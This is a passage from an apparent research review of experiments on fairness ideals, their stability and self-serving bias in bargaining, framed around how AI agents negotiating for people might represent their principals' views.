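Business owners and managers negotiate often and may be among the first to use AI agents for large sums, so their ideals matter out of proportion to their numbers. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) concludes that richer people are generally more meritocratic than others in the same country. American studies of the very wealthy and of business students have produced different results.

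*Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023) compared Americans in the top 5 percent by income or wealth with the other 95 percent. About 60 percent of each group were meritocrats. But 25 percent of the wealthy were libertarians, compared with 13 percent of the rest, and 9 percent were egalitarians, compared with 17 percent. People who had become wealthy themselves were especially accepting of inequality, while those born into wealth had views similar to the general public's. Business owners tolerated the most inequality of any group in the study.

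*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell, nine in ten of whom wanted managerial jobs. The experiment took place during mandatory classes, which reduced the risk that only people with unusual views would take part. The students divided money between pairs of online workers. In each pair, one worker had won $6, either by a coin flip or by performing better.

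On average, the students let coin-flip winners keep about 71 percent of the money, while spectators in four samples of the general American population let them keep about 65 percent. The gap almost vanished when the winners had performed better, with the students letting them keep 80 percent and the general population 79. When coin flips decided the winners, the students differed clearly from two of the four general samples but not from the other two, one of which was the American sample of Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden.

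The students differed more strikingly from the American sample in their response to waste. When redistribution destroyed half of the money moved, the students' average Gini coefficient rose by 0.21, compared with 0.01 in the American sample. A bargaining breakdown wastes everything at stake, so if future managers dislike waste as much in their own disputes, they may accept an unfair deal more readily than other people. This would partly offset any extra conflict caused by their ideals.

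Preuss and colleagues could not assign 44 percent of the students to any of the usual types. This group included people with an intermediate view, whom they call moderates and who made up almost a fifth of all the students. Moderates took some money from lucky winners, but less than an equal split required, and took still less or nothing from winners who had performed better. They matter for bargaining because a moderate with a lucky windfall claims more than half of it but less than all of it. A system that had to label every principal as an egalitarian, meritocrat or libertarian would get that claim wrong.

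### How much the estimates vary

In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, an online research platform, between 2020 and 2022. The next table compares their results with those of the other spectator studies and includes a small sample from the Survey of Consumer Expectations, a survey of American households. All the figures use one decision per spectator and the same rules for identifying types.

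| Sample | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden) | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| Americans (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden) | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| Americans (Cohn and colleagues) | 17.5% | 60.3% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Americans (Harrs and Sterba) | 14.6% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| Americans (Survey of Consumer Expectations) | 8.6% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |
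| Wealthiest 5 percent of Americans (Cohn and colleagues) | 9.0% | 59.1% | 25.2% | 6.8% |
| American MBA students (Preuss and colleagues) | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

The share of libertarians in the general American samples ranges from 9 to 40 percent. The standard errors of those two estimates are 1 and 5 percentage points, so chance alone cannot explain the spread. The spread is also larger than the difference between Americans and Norwegians in the study that compared them directly. Differences in recruitment may explain some of the variation. For example, Harrs and Sterba's sample overrepresented liberals. The egalitarian share varies less, from 9 to 17 percent across the general American samples, and is far below the 36 percent found in Norway. The evidence for a difference between the two countries is therefore stronger for egalitarians than for libertarians.

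Asking each person for two decisions changes the estimates too. Harrs and Sterba had every participant judge one inequality caused by luck and one caused by performance, so they could classify individuals. Of 1,975 responses, 49.7 percent were meritocratic, 11.9 percent egalitarian and 5.3 percent libertarian. The egalitarian and libertarian shares are 3 to 4 percentage points lower than in the table. The one-decision method assumes that anyone who leaves a lucky winner with everything would do the same for a productive winner, but some people do not.

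A third of the responses fitted no type, but the other two-thirds seem to reflect real convictions. Harrs and Sterba gave part of the sample an additional case in which participants did not know whether luck or performance had decided the winner. Of the people with an identifiable type, 93 percent chose an amount that was between their two earlier choices or equal to one of them. Egalitarians also supported redistributive policies more strongly than libertarians did. The gap was nearly twice as large as the one between the lowest and highest income groups.

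### What each method measures

Cappelen and colleagues preferred to study decisions about participants' own money because people who answer surveys or judge strangers never have to show that they would act on their ideals. They also argued that such answers can depend heavily on how researchers describe the situation. Preuss and colleagues favor decisions in which participants have no stake, because otherwise researchers can separate fairness from self-interest only with strong assumptions about the mathematical form of people's preferences. The Norwegian student experiment comes closer to the position of someone in a negotiation, but its estimates of how many people hold each ideal depend on a model. The spectator studies need fewer assumptions and have larger samples, but they show only what people think is fair for others.

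Questionnaires are cheaper than either and can describe realistic cases with large sums. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, tested whether people answer them differently when nothing depends on the answer. They compared a questionnaire with paid spectator decisions that could set a real person's monthly earnings, at $500 or more. The results were nearly identical, and the preferences that the questionnaire measured were stable over time. This supports using questionnaires to find out what a principal thinks is fair. But the spectators had no money of their own at stake, so the experiment does not show that people would give the same answers about their own disputes.

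The methods also classify people differently. The student experiment put everyone into one of three types, while the spectator studies left between 7 and 44 percent unclassified. Hufe and Weishaar found that most people held intermediate positions, with strict egalitarians and libertarians less common. Assigning everyone one of three ideals therefore probably exaggerates how far apart people are.

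The situations also differ. The students earned income by choosing how much to invest, and that amount was multiplied by a return they were assigned. In the spectator studies, one worker started with everything because of a lottery or a better performance. Someone might think that Ben deserves all the money his goods brought in, even the part due to a lucky price, but that nobody deserves a lottery prize. That person would look like a libertarian in the student experiment and a meritocrat in the spectator studies.

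### Which pairs are likely to disagree

An American and a Norwegian are only slightly more likely to hold different fairness ideals than two people from the same country. Among people who fit one of the three types in the study by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, a randomly chosen American and Norwegian would have different ideals 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for two Americans and 61 percent for two Norwegians.

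Who is ahead matters much more. Suppose one party receives a windfall by luck, and each party claims the amount it would award itself as a spectator. A libertarian winner claims all of the money and an egalitarian or meritocratic loser claims half, so together they claim one and a half times what there is. The same shares imply that this conflict would arise in the following percentages of random pairs.

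| | American loser | Norwegian loser |
|---|---|---|
| American winner | 23% | 30% |
| Norwegian winner | 10% | 13% |

The figure is highest for pairs with an American winner and a Norwegian loser, and lowest for pairs with the roles reversed. An American winner is more likely to want to keep everything, and a Norwegian loser is more likely to expect half. A Norwegian winner is less likely to want everything, and an American loser is more likely to be a libertarian who claims nothing. If the winner had won by performing better instead, an egalitarian loser would still claim half, while everyone else would award the winner more than half. An egalitarian loser would then disagree with a winner who isn't egalitarian in 32 percent of pairs with an American winner and a Norwegian loser, and in 11 percent with the roles reversed.

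The figures for windfalls are rough because they depend on the estimated share of libertarians among Americans. Using the lowest and highest estimates from the general American samples, the 30 percent figure falls to 11 percent or rises to 40 percent, while the 32 percent figure for performance stays between 30 and 35 percent. Conflict over a windfall could be more common between a Chinese winner and a Norwegian loser, since most people in China opposed redistributing such gains and most Norwegians split them equally.

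An employer usually holds the revenue before negotiating pay with a worker, so a libertarian employer's ideal favors the employer. If the employer resembles the wealthiest 5 percent in Cohn and colleagues' study and the worker resembles the general sample, a conflict over a lucky gain would arise in 23 percent of pairs, compared with 12 percent for two people from the general sample. But the wealthy group is only a stand-in for employers, and many employers are organizations whose negotiating position does not reflect one person's ideal.

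People who share an ideal can still disagree about the facts. Participants in the experiments are told whether luck or performance decided the outcome, but the parties to a real dispute have to judge this themselves. Harrs and Sterba found that meritocrats who thought economic inequality came mainly from luck supported redistribution as strongly as egalitarians did, while those who thought it came mainly from merit opposed redistribution at least as strongly as libertarians did. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) reports that Cappelen and Tungodden also stress that people with the same meritocratic ideal can differ sharply over how much inequality to accept. Even if Anna and Ben are both meritocrats, they may make incompatible claims because he credits his $30 price to good judgment and she credits it to a lucky market. A delegate that had learned only Anna's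 ideal would lack the information to choose which claim to make for her.

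## Whether people keep their fairness ideals when their own money is at stake

A delegate that records Anna's view of fairness once and then bargains for her relies on her still holding that view months later, in situations where it costs her money, and when she has a stake in the outcome, not only when she is a spectator. People's views seem fairly stable while their circumstances stay the same, but many people switch ideals from one situation to the next, and bargainers who have contributed more than their partner often abandon the ideal they stated beforehand.

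### Over time

The preferences Hufe and Weishaar measured were stable over time, but a change in someone's life can alter what they think is fair. Barr, Miller and Ubeda (2016), in *The Moral Consequences of Becoming Unemployed*, compared the same people before and after some of them left work or full-time education for unemployment. They ran experimental sessions in 2013 and again a year later in Bilbao and Córdoba, two Spanish cities with high unemployment.

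Participants played in groups of four, with starting amounts of €16, €12, €10 and €6. Each participant redistributed the money among all four as they saw fit, and one participant's distribution, picked at random, determined what everyone received. In about two-thirds of the first-year sessions, the starting amounts depended on how well people had sorted colored gravel for seven minutes. In the rest, the amounts were assigned at random.

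The researchers measured how much more each participant gave to others who had started with more. Participants' own earnings did not depend on how they divided money among the other three, so plain self-interest does not explain these choices. The table shows how much more participants gave, on average, to someone who had earned €16 rather than €6.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in work or education | €2.40 | €3.40 |
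| Became unemployed | €2.10 | €0.50 |

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first year but clearly differed in the second. By then, people who had lost their place in work or education had largely stopped rewarding what others earned. Neither group gave much weight to random starting amounts in either year.

The analysis covers 151 people. Almost half of the first-year participants did not return, although those who returned resembled those who did not. People also do not become unemployed at random, so something else could have changed both their jobs and their views. Barr and colleagues checked for changes in health, fatalism and effort at the gravel task, and none explained the result. The newly unemployed did not start keeping noticeably more for themselves. The effect was also similar for former students, whose income had not necessarily fallen, which suggests that being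 unemployed mattered more than having less money.

These group averages show that a record of a principal's views can go out of date. A delegate that learned its principal's views before a job loss might insist on rewarding past effort after the principal had stopped caring much about it. The averages do not show whether each person who stayed in work kept the same view.

### From one situation to another

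A fairness ideal can favor someone in one dispute and cost them money in the next. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, tested whether people stick to one ideal when this happens. Sixty Oxford students each made 20 decisions about how to divide money with a changing partner who could not refuse. Before each decision, both partners unscrambled up to ten words and earned four tokens per word. Each then had a 50 percent chance of losing half their tokens.

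Suppose Anna unscrambles eight words and earns 32 tokens, while Ben unscrambles five and earns 20. If bad luck halves Anna's tokens, they have 36 left to divide. A strict egalitarian would give her 18, a liberal egalitarian about 22 and a libertarian 16. If it halves Ben's instead, they have 42 left, and she would get 21, about 26 and 32 under the same three ideals. Anna would get the most under the liberal egalitarian ideal in the first case and under the libertarian ideal in the second.

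Participants took everything in 43 percent of the decisions. They matched the strict egalitarian rule exactly in 18.5 percent, and the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules in about 9 percent each. Ubeda found little sign of a mixture of ideals when following individuals through their 20 decisions, although these totals resemble the mixture among the Norwegian students. Of the 60 students, 29 followed the same rule at least 17 times: 21 took everything, seven split equally and one left their partner a token amount. Nobody followed the liberal egalitarian or libertarian rule that consistently.

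The others tended to use whichever rule paid them best. Of the decisions that matched one of the three ideals, 77 percent matched the most profitable one. This was true of 83 percent of liberal egalitarian decisions and 88 percent of libertarian ones. When asked which rule they had used, one student said they "did all three depending on the situation".

Arithmetic errors may explain some of the inconsistency. Half of 36 is easy to work out, but a liberal egalitarian has to work out 32/52 of 36. Ubeda counted only exact matches, so someone who tried to follow the rule but missed by one token would not count as following it. Such errors would not explain why people matched the profitable rule so much more often than the others. Equality may also be easier to stick to because it has only one meaning, while people who want to reward contributions can switch between effort and results without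 feeling that they have changed their principle.

The share that students kept also rose with repetition, by about a third of a percentage point per round, or roughly 6 points over the whole session. Ubeda compares this with a 2007 experiment by Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann, in which people played the same set of games repeatedly and only selfish choices were stable over time. A record of a principal's first few decisions may therefore make the principal look more generous than they would be after many rounds of bargaining.

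### From judging to bargaining

The students at Oxford had complete power over the money. Luhan, Poulsen and Roos studied people who had to agree on a division. To learn each person's ideal before the bargaining, they asked their 72 participants, students at the Ruhr University in Bochum, Germany, seven questions about how two imaginary people should divide what they had produced together. The participants did not yet know what the rest of the experiment involved.

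They then earned money from a quiz similar to an IQ test, which stood for talent; from counting ones on screens full of zeros and ones, which stood for effort; and from a coin toss. The best third in each of the first two tasks earned €12, the middle third €8 and the bottom third €5. Winning the coin toss added €3. Each participant bargained with five different partners in turn, each time over the pair's combined earnings. Each pair had five minutes, could chat freely and could make offers at any time. An accepted offer was binding, and both got nothing if time ran out without a deal. One of the five rounds, chosen at random, counted for payment.

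After the bargaining, the participants answered a shorter questionnaire about imaginary people. Meritocrats here are participants who would let people keep income from both talent and effort, but not from luck.

| Stated ideal | Before bargaining | After bargaining | Gave the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 0 | 7 | none |
| Liberal egalitarian | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| Meritocrat | 32 | 25 | 13 |
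| Libertarian | 21 | 32 | 15 |

Only 34 of the 72 people, or 47 percent, kept the same ideal over the session of about two hours. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, about 31 percent would have matched. Libertarians were the most stable group. Some of the changes may be noise, since people's answers did not fit any single ideal perfectly. Luhan and colleagues found similar results when they compared only the two questions that appeared in both questionnaires, so the length of the questionnaires does not explain the changes.

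The gap between what people said and what they asked for was larger. In 131 cases, a person's stated ideal called for a different first offer than the most favorable of the four ideals did. The next table shows what people did in these cases.

| Who made the offer | Cases | Followed their stated ideal | Followed the most favorable ideal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed more than their partner | 61 | 3% | 92% | 5% |
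| Contributed less than their partner | 58 | 33% | 7% | 60% |
| Everyone, including 12 cases in neither group | 131 | 18% | 51% | 31% |

People who had contributed more nearly always asked for whatever favored them most, which usually meant keeping everything they had earned. People who had contributed less were more restrained, typically asking for about three-quarters of their own earnings and a quarter of their partner's, halfway between the libertarian division and an equal split. Offers depended little on whether the money came from effort, talent or luck, or on which fairness ideal people had stated. Liberal egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians made similar offers on average.

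If Anna and Ben behaved this way, Ben would claim the $750 that his goods brought in and Anna would claim about $380, so their claims would exceed the $1,000 by only about $130. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, the weight on fairness, if it were the same for both, would have to exceed 100 to rule out a deal, far above the averages they cite. This fits with the Bochum experiment, where bargaining seems to have rarely failed. Luhan and colleagues do not report a disagreement rate, but 36 pairs each bargained five times, for 180 negotiations in total, and the analysis includes 175 accepted deals. At most five negotiations, or about 3 percent, ended without a deal.

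Stated ideals predicted the final deals better than they predicted the opening offers. Luhan and colleagues used a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which each party measures its gain from a share close to what it considers fair. The model explained 94.5 percent of the variation in the agreed amounts when they used people's stated ideals, and 96.2 percent when they used the self-serving claims described above. The version with self-serving claims had an advantage because the researchers estimated the lower contributors' claims from offers in the same experiment. The small difference does not show that stated ideals guided the bargaining, because any of the ideals people favored would have predicted much of the outcome. Nobody had favored an equal split beforehand, and the ideals they did favor generally give more to the person who produced more.

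### Sincere bias and bargaining tactics

A self-serving first offer can be sincere or tactical, and the difference affects the risk of deadlock. If Ben has come to believe that he deserves $750, the lowest share he will accept has risen too, whereas it stays the same if he is asking for $750 only to leave room for concessions.

In *Fair Shares* (2000), the economist James Konow argues that such shifts are sincere. People feel uncomfortable when they take more than they think is fair, which is a form of cognitive dissonance. They can reduce the discomfort by taking less or by persuading themselves that the larger amount is fair. Konow's experiments with money that people had produced jointly supported this explanation. If people have really changed their minds, their new belief should also affect their judgments about strangers. Participants who had first divided money between themselves and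 others did carry their bias over to these judgments. Babcock and colleagues found that people playing opponents in a lawsuit also judged fairness in their own favor.

The rise in the number of libertarians in Bochum, from 21 to 32, is consistent with Konow's explanation, because the second questionnaire again concerned other people's money. But there were also seven new strict egalitarians, so not everyone moved the same way, and the published table does not separate those who had contributed more from those who had contributed less. Rustichini and Villeval, in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences* (2014), also asked people what was fair before and after they played for money, the first time without telling them which role they would have. Participants later adjusted their principles, but only in games where their choices had no strategic consequences. Bargaining over a deal that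 the other side can refuse does have such consequences, so this result gives some reason to think that inflated offers in bargaining are often tactical. Selfish people and people with more power departed further from their stated principles.

If bias comes from having a stake, judging a dispute impartially first might protect against it, as Halko and Miettinen (2017) expected in *From ideals to deals*. In their experiment at the University of Turku in Finland, a rich stakeholder who started with €6 and a poor one who started with nothing had to divide another €12. Two arbitrators with no stake in the division each proposed a split. Each stakeholder also chose a split, as if the decision were theirs alone, and made a separate bargaining demand. If the two demands added up to more than €12, everyone in the group got nothing, including the arbitrators. The computer picked at random which decision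 counted. Over three rounds, everyone alternated between the roles of stakeholder and arbitrator.

The arbitrators mostly gave the poor stakeholder either €6, which splits the new money equally, or €9, which makes the two stakeholders' totals equal. In the first round they gave €6.94 on average. The next table shows what stakeholders chose when they had never been an arbitrator and when they had just been one for a round.

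| | No experience as arbitrator | Just after being an arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Poor stakeholder's own split: amount for the poor | €7.43 | €8.26 |
| Rich stakeholder's own split: amount for the poor | €5.13 | €5.24 |
| Poor stakeholder's bargaining demand | €6.07 | €6.31 |
| Rich stakeholder's bargaining demand | €5.40 | €4.72 |

Stakeholders who had been arbitrators made choices further from the arbitrators' average when they could decide alone. The gap between what the poor would take and what the rich would give them grew from €2.30 to €3.02. Halko and Miettinen suggest that judging the case made people more aware of the argument for compensating the poor, which poor stakeholders could then use in their own favor. In bargaining, however, rich stakeholders asked for less after they had been arbitrators, and the demands of the poor did not change significantly. The average demands therefore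 left more money unclaimed, which would make deadlock less likely, although averages do not show how many pairs asked for more than was available.

The wider gap needs confirming in another experiment, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and changed their prediction after looking at the first 60 participants, who seem to be part of the final sample. The rich stakeholders may also have seen a low demand as making up for a selfish split, since only one decision would count.

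Halko and Miettinen, unlike Konow, found no sign that people who had been stakeholders became biased judges. When they arbitrated after the first round, former rich stakeholders gave the poor €7.11 on average, and former poor stakeholders gave the poor €6.75. Nobody in the experiment had earned their starting amount, and Konow had also found less bias when people had not caused the differences between them. Bias may therefore be a bigger problem in disputes over joint work than in disputes over windfalls.

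### The Norwegian test for opportunism

The 2007 experiment by Cappelen, Hole and colleagues seems to contradict this evidence. All three ideals required an equal split in 44 of its 190 decisions, but could require different splits in the other 146. A student who chose the most favorable ideal each time could have justified keeping 59.3 percent on average in these ambiguous cases, compared with 50 percent in the others. But the students asked for 73 percent in the ambiguous cases and 71 percent in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.28). Cappelen and colleagues concluded that some students might be exploiting the ambiguity, but saw little reason to think many were.

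A referee for the journal objected that this comparison could hide opportunism because nobody can ask for more than 100 percent. Suppose Anna and Ben are both sincere liberal egalitarians and each wants 30 percentage points more than is fair. If all the ideals require an equal split, both ask for 80 percent. If their ideal awards Anna 80 percent and Ben 20, Ben asks for 50 percent and Anna, who would like 110, asks for 100. Their average request falls from 80 percent to 75 even though neither has changed ideals. Without opportunism, average requests should be lower in ambiguous cases, so even a small rise could be much stronger evidence of opportunism than it appears.

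In reply, Cappelen and colleagues pointed out that about 30 percent of participants asked for everything in both kinds of cases. The limit did not seem to hold back more people in the ambiguous cases, so they saw no reason to expect lower requests there. This answers much of the objection, but the share of people at the limit does not show how far beyond it they would have gone, which could differ between the two kinds of cases.

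A bigger weakness is that the test could easily have missed a lot of opportunism. The students who took everything could not ask for more, whatever ideal they used to justify it. If only the other 70 percent could respond, full opportunism would have raised the average request by about 6.5 percentage points, not 9.3. The reported p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 9, a range consistent with either no opportunism or a great deal of it.

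Cappelen and colleagues made two further checks on whether students had tailored their ideals to their circumstances. They took a model that gives each student a fixed ideal and applied it separately to the ambiguous and unambiguous cases, and to students with high and low returns. The model should have fitted badly if students had tailored their ideals, but the researchers could not reject it for any group. Although these checks use the full range of requests, not just the average, failing to reject the model is weak evidence because one of the groups has only 44 decisions.

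The difference between the Norwegian and German results could still be real. Luhan and colleagues suggest that people feel freer to ask for a lot when a partner can refuse, because both are then responsible for the result. But the students at Oxford decided alone, as the Norwegian students did, and most of those who followed a fairness rule chose the profitable one. Ubeda's experiment is also better at detecting switches because it observed each person 20 times instead of twice. If the Norwegian students switched too, the estimated shares of the three ideals describe how often people used each one, not how many people were committed to it.

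### How well a recorded view predicts a later claim

In Bochum, a third of all first offers matched the ideal that the person had stated less than two hours earlier. When the stated ideal was also the one that favored the person most, 71 percent matched. A stated ideal therefore predicts the first offer well mainly when it agrees with self-interest. For people who have contributed more than the other side, the two sides' contributions predict the first offer much better than anything these people said beforehand.

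In Ubeda's experiment, observing one choice by a committed egalitarian would have been enough to predict nearly all of that person's later choices, and the same was true of students who always took everything. These two groups made up just under half of the students. But someone who splits equally once may be a committed egalitarian or may be in a situation where an equal split benefits them financially. A system can tell which is true only by observing choices in which the person's apparent ideal costs them money.

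Asking people about fairness can also change what they do. In a follow-up experiment in 2011, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues had some students state an ideal before they produced any money. Luhan and colleagues report that the estimated share of strict egalitarians was 20 percent among these students and 43.5 percent among those who weren't asked. But in Bochum, people bargained in much the same way whether or not they had filled in the first questionnaire. Interviewing a principal before the delegate starts work might therefore influence the principal's views as well as record them, but the evidence is mixed.

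A delegate that follows a person's recorded view may claim less or more than the person would. If Ben tells his delegate that only effort should count, it would claim $200 for him, while the German results suggest that he would ask for $750 himself. If Anna says the same, her delegate would claim $800, about twice what someone in her position would probably ask for, although none of the German students faced such a large gap between effort and income.

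## How often people with conflicting claims fail to agree

Most people with conflicting claims still reach a deal. In experiments where a failed negotiation left both sides with nothing, failure rates ranged from under 5 percent to 23 percent, and conflict more often delayed a deal than prevented one. In some experiments where a judge or an arbitrator would decide the matter if the pair could not, about a third of pairs failed to agree.

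### Claims that exceed the money

*Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2003) reports an experiment in Vienna in which 90 students held claims that an imaginary employer could no longer meet. The students worked in pairs as heads of two departments and took a general-knowledge quiz. The better performer in each pair received a claim to 1,660 points of the firm's 2,490-point salary budget, and the other received a claim to 830. Each pair then rolled dice, with an 11 in 12 chance that the budget would shrink to 2,050 points, worth about €15. The two then had 15 minutes to agree by computer on how to divide the budget. They could attach messages to their offers, but not threats. If they failed to agree, they earned only a fee for attending.

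Before bargaining, each student privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. On average, quiz winners put the winner's fair share at 64.0 percent and losers put it at 61.6 percent. The most common answer was two-thirds, the same proportion as in the original claims. Losers largely accepted that winners deserved more, but in 23 of the 45 pairs, the fair shares the two students named for themselves added up to more than the budget.

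Of the 44 pairs that bargained for real money, seven (16 percent) failed to agree. Conflict also slowed the pairs that did agree. Those with compatible views took 435 seconds on average, while those with incompatible views took 737. Many pairs settled in the last minute, and their views of the fair share were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 0.3 for pairs that settled earlier.

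The gap in fairness judgments did not clearly predict failure. It averaged 4.8 points in pairs that failed and 2.0 in pairs that agreed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.38). How people bargained was a better predictor. First offers were 27.6 points apart in pairs that failed and 13.7 in pairs that agreed, and the pairs that failed made smaller and later concessions. Gächter and Riedl argue that fairness judgments mattered indirectly, because they were correlated with both offers and concessions. This is plausible, but seven failures are too few to test it well, and a high opening demand can also be a tactic.

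Birkeland and Tungodden's model does not easily explain these failures. Even if both students had insisted on their original claims of 1,660 and 830 points, a deal would have been impossible only if the weight they both placed on fairness exceeded about 42. With a gap of 4.8 points, that weight would have had to exceed 800. Both figures are far above the average weights that Birkeland and Tungodden cite. Most of the pairs that failed probably could have chosen a division that both preferred to nothing, but they did not agree on one in time.

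### Knowing who contributed more

Much vaguer claims can also cause conflict. In *Performance Information, Production Uncertainty, and Subjective Entitlements in Bargaining*, Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015) used a similar quiz with 174 pairs in Maastricht but promised no one a particular amount. Each pair bargained for up to ten minutes over a budget worth between €9 and €18, and earned nothing from it if they failed to agree. Some pairs learned who had done better in the quiz, but not by how much, and others learned neither.

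The researchers also varied how they set the budget. In one version it depended entirely on the pair's correct answers, and in the other it had a 75 percent chance of being random. The ranges in the table cover both versions and leave out 22 pairs who tied.

| | Not told who did better | Told who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share for the winner, according to winners | 53–55% | 59–62% |
| Fair share for the winner, according to losers | 54–57% | 52–53% |
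| Average time to reach a deal | 269–271 seconds | 395–494 seconds |
| Deals that split the money equally | 68–74% | 9–14% |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 1 of 78 | 3 of 74 |

Knowing who had done better was enough to create incompatible claims and delay agreement, but failures remained rare. Among informed pairs, the average gap between winners' and losers' judgments was 7 to 9 points, compared with 2.5 in Vienna, yet only 4 percent of these pairs failed, so a wider gap does not necessarily lead to more failures. The Vienna students may have failed more often because they had claims to exact amounts, which gave them something firmer to defend. But they could also send messages, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the cause.

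These results go against the common assumption that more information makes agreement easier. An earlier version of the paper, *Information, uncertainty, and subjective entitlements in bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Riedl, 2010), quotes an example from the economists Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein in which two people put different amounts of time into a project. If they know how much each worked, the one who worked more will want pay in proportion to effort and the other will want equal pay. Without that information, they cannot base pay on effort and may settle more easily.

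*Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports simulated negotiations in which failure to settle led to a strike that was costly for both sides. People's judgments of a fair outcome favored their own side, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was larger. Background information about the dispute made the bias worse. Anna and Ben might agree quickly if they had no records of who did what, but a lot of mixed evidence would give each of them material for a case in their own favor.

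Randomness in the budget had a milder effect in Maastricht. When the budget might have been random, informed pairs settled in 395 seconds instead of 494, but their views of the fair share hardly changed.

### When every refusal costs money

*Negotiation under possible third party settlement* (Birkeland, 2010) reports a 2008 experiment with 56 students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration. The students typed text for ten minutes and earned either 0.75 or 1.50 kroner per correct word, depending on a random draw. Each then bargained with four partners in turn over the pair's combined earnings. The two took turns making offers and could not send messages. There was no deadline, but each refusal reduced the money by 4 percent, whereas the students in Vienna and Maastricht could wait until the last second without losing anything.

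All 112 negotiations ended in a deal, but Birkeland and Tungodden report that unequal pairs went beyond five rounds more often than equal pairs. Pairs that went beyond five rounds lost at least 18 percent of their money. On average, pairs took 3.3 rounds and lost 8 percent. Because each student took part in four negotiations, the difference between equal and unequal pairs is weaker evidence than it would be with 112 separate pairs.

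Selfishness seems to have caused some of the delay. Before bargaining, the students had divided money with partners who could not refuse. About a third offered less than any of the three fairness ideals required, and offering this little was correlated with higher losses in the negotiations.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 57 percent of the students favored dividing the money in proportion to words typed, 39 percent favored letting each person keep what they had earned, and 4 percent favored an equal split. Yet 56 percent of the deals were equal splits. Birkeland and Tungodden note that equal splits were typical when bargaining went on for many rounds. The students seem to have accepted them as a compromise.

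### Whether biased judgments cause impasse

The correlations between fairness judgments and delay do not prove that one causes the other, because a stubborn person might both claim more and concede less. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues addressed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when people learned which side of a dispute they were on.

Participants played the two sides in a lawsuit based on a real case from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other side had read them too. Each participant then judged what settlement would be fair from a neutral point of view and guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus.

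The lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describe the rest of the procedure. The two sides had 30 minutes to settle, and every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. They submitted sealed bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint, and if not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and each side paid $25,000 in fees. Both sides would have been better off settling for that amount at the start.

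Some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and made both judgments. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were more likely to end in impasse. Since the researchers chose the timing, a tendency for stubborn people to make large claims cannot explain this result. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the analysis accounted for the gap between the two sides' judgments.

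Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce the bias in *Creating Convergence*. They used the same case with 98 MBA students in Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted toward their grade in a negotiation class. All the students knew their roles before reading the case. About half of the pairs then read a note warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are surprised by the judge's ruling. The note included instructions to list those weaknesses.

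| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |

On average across both groups, the plaintiff's prediction was $41,800 higher than the defendant's in pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 higher in pairs that settled. In earlier experiments, simply telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

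The list may not explain the whole effect. The note also told students that rulings tend to be worse than people expect, which could have made them more cautious by itself. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that participants in any experiment may pick up cues about what the researchers want.

The two lawsuit experiments are the main causal evidence that self-serving judgments produce impasse. But they do not show that people refused deals on principle, because a biased prediction can block a settlement even between people who care only about money. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award P and the defendant expects D, and each would pay a further F in legal fees if they never settled. The plaintiff will take anything above P − F, and the defendant will pay anything up to D + F. A settlement is possible only if

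P − D ≤ 2F

Before the first bids, F is $25,000, so the predictions can be up to $50,000 apart without ruling out a deal. After three failed rounds, F is $10,000 and the limit falls to $20,000. In the last round no further fees are at stake, so no deal is possible if P exceeds D. Anna and Ben have no judge whose ruling they could predict, so they can't fail because both expect to win in court, though biased views of what is fair could still keep them from agreeing.

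Gächter and Riedl's second experiment suggests that preventing bias does not always help people agree. Another 22 pairs answered the question about a fair division before they took the quiz, so nobody yet knew who would win. Eventual winners and losers gave almost the same answers, and these did not predict how they would bargain. Five of these pairs (23 percent) failed to agree, which is not significantly different from the 16 percent in the main experiment.

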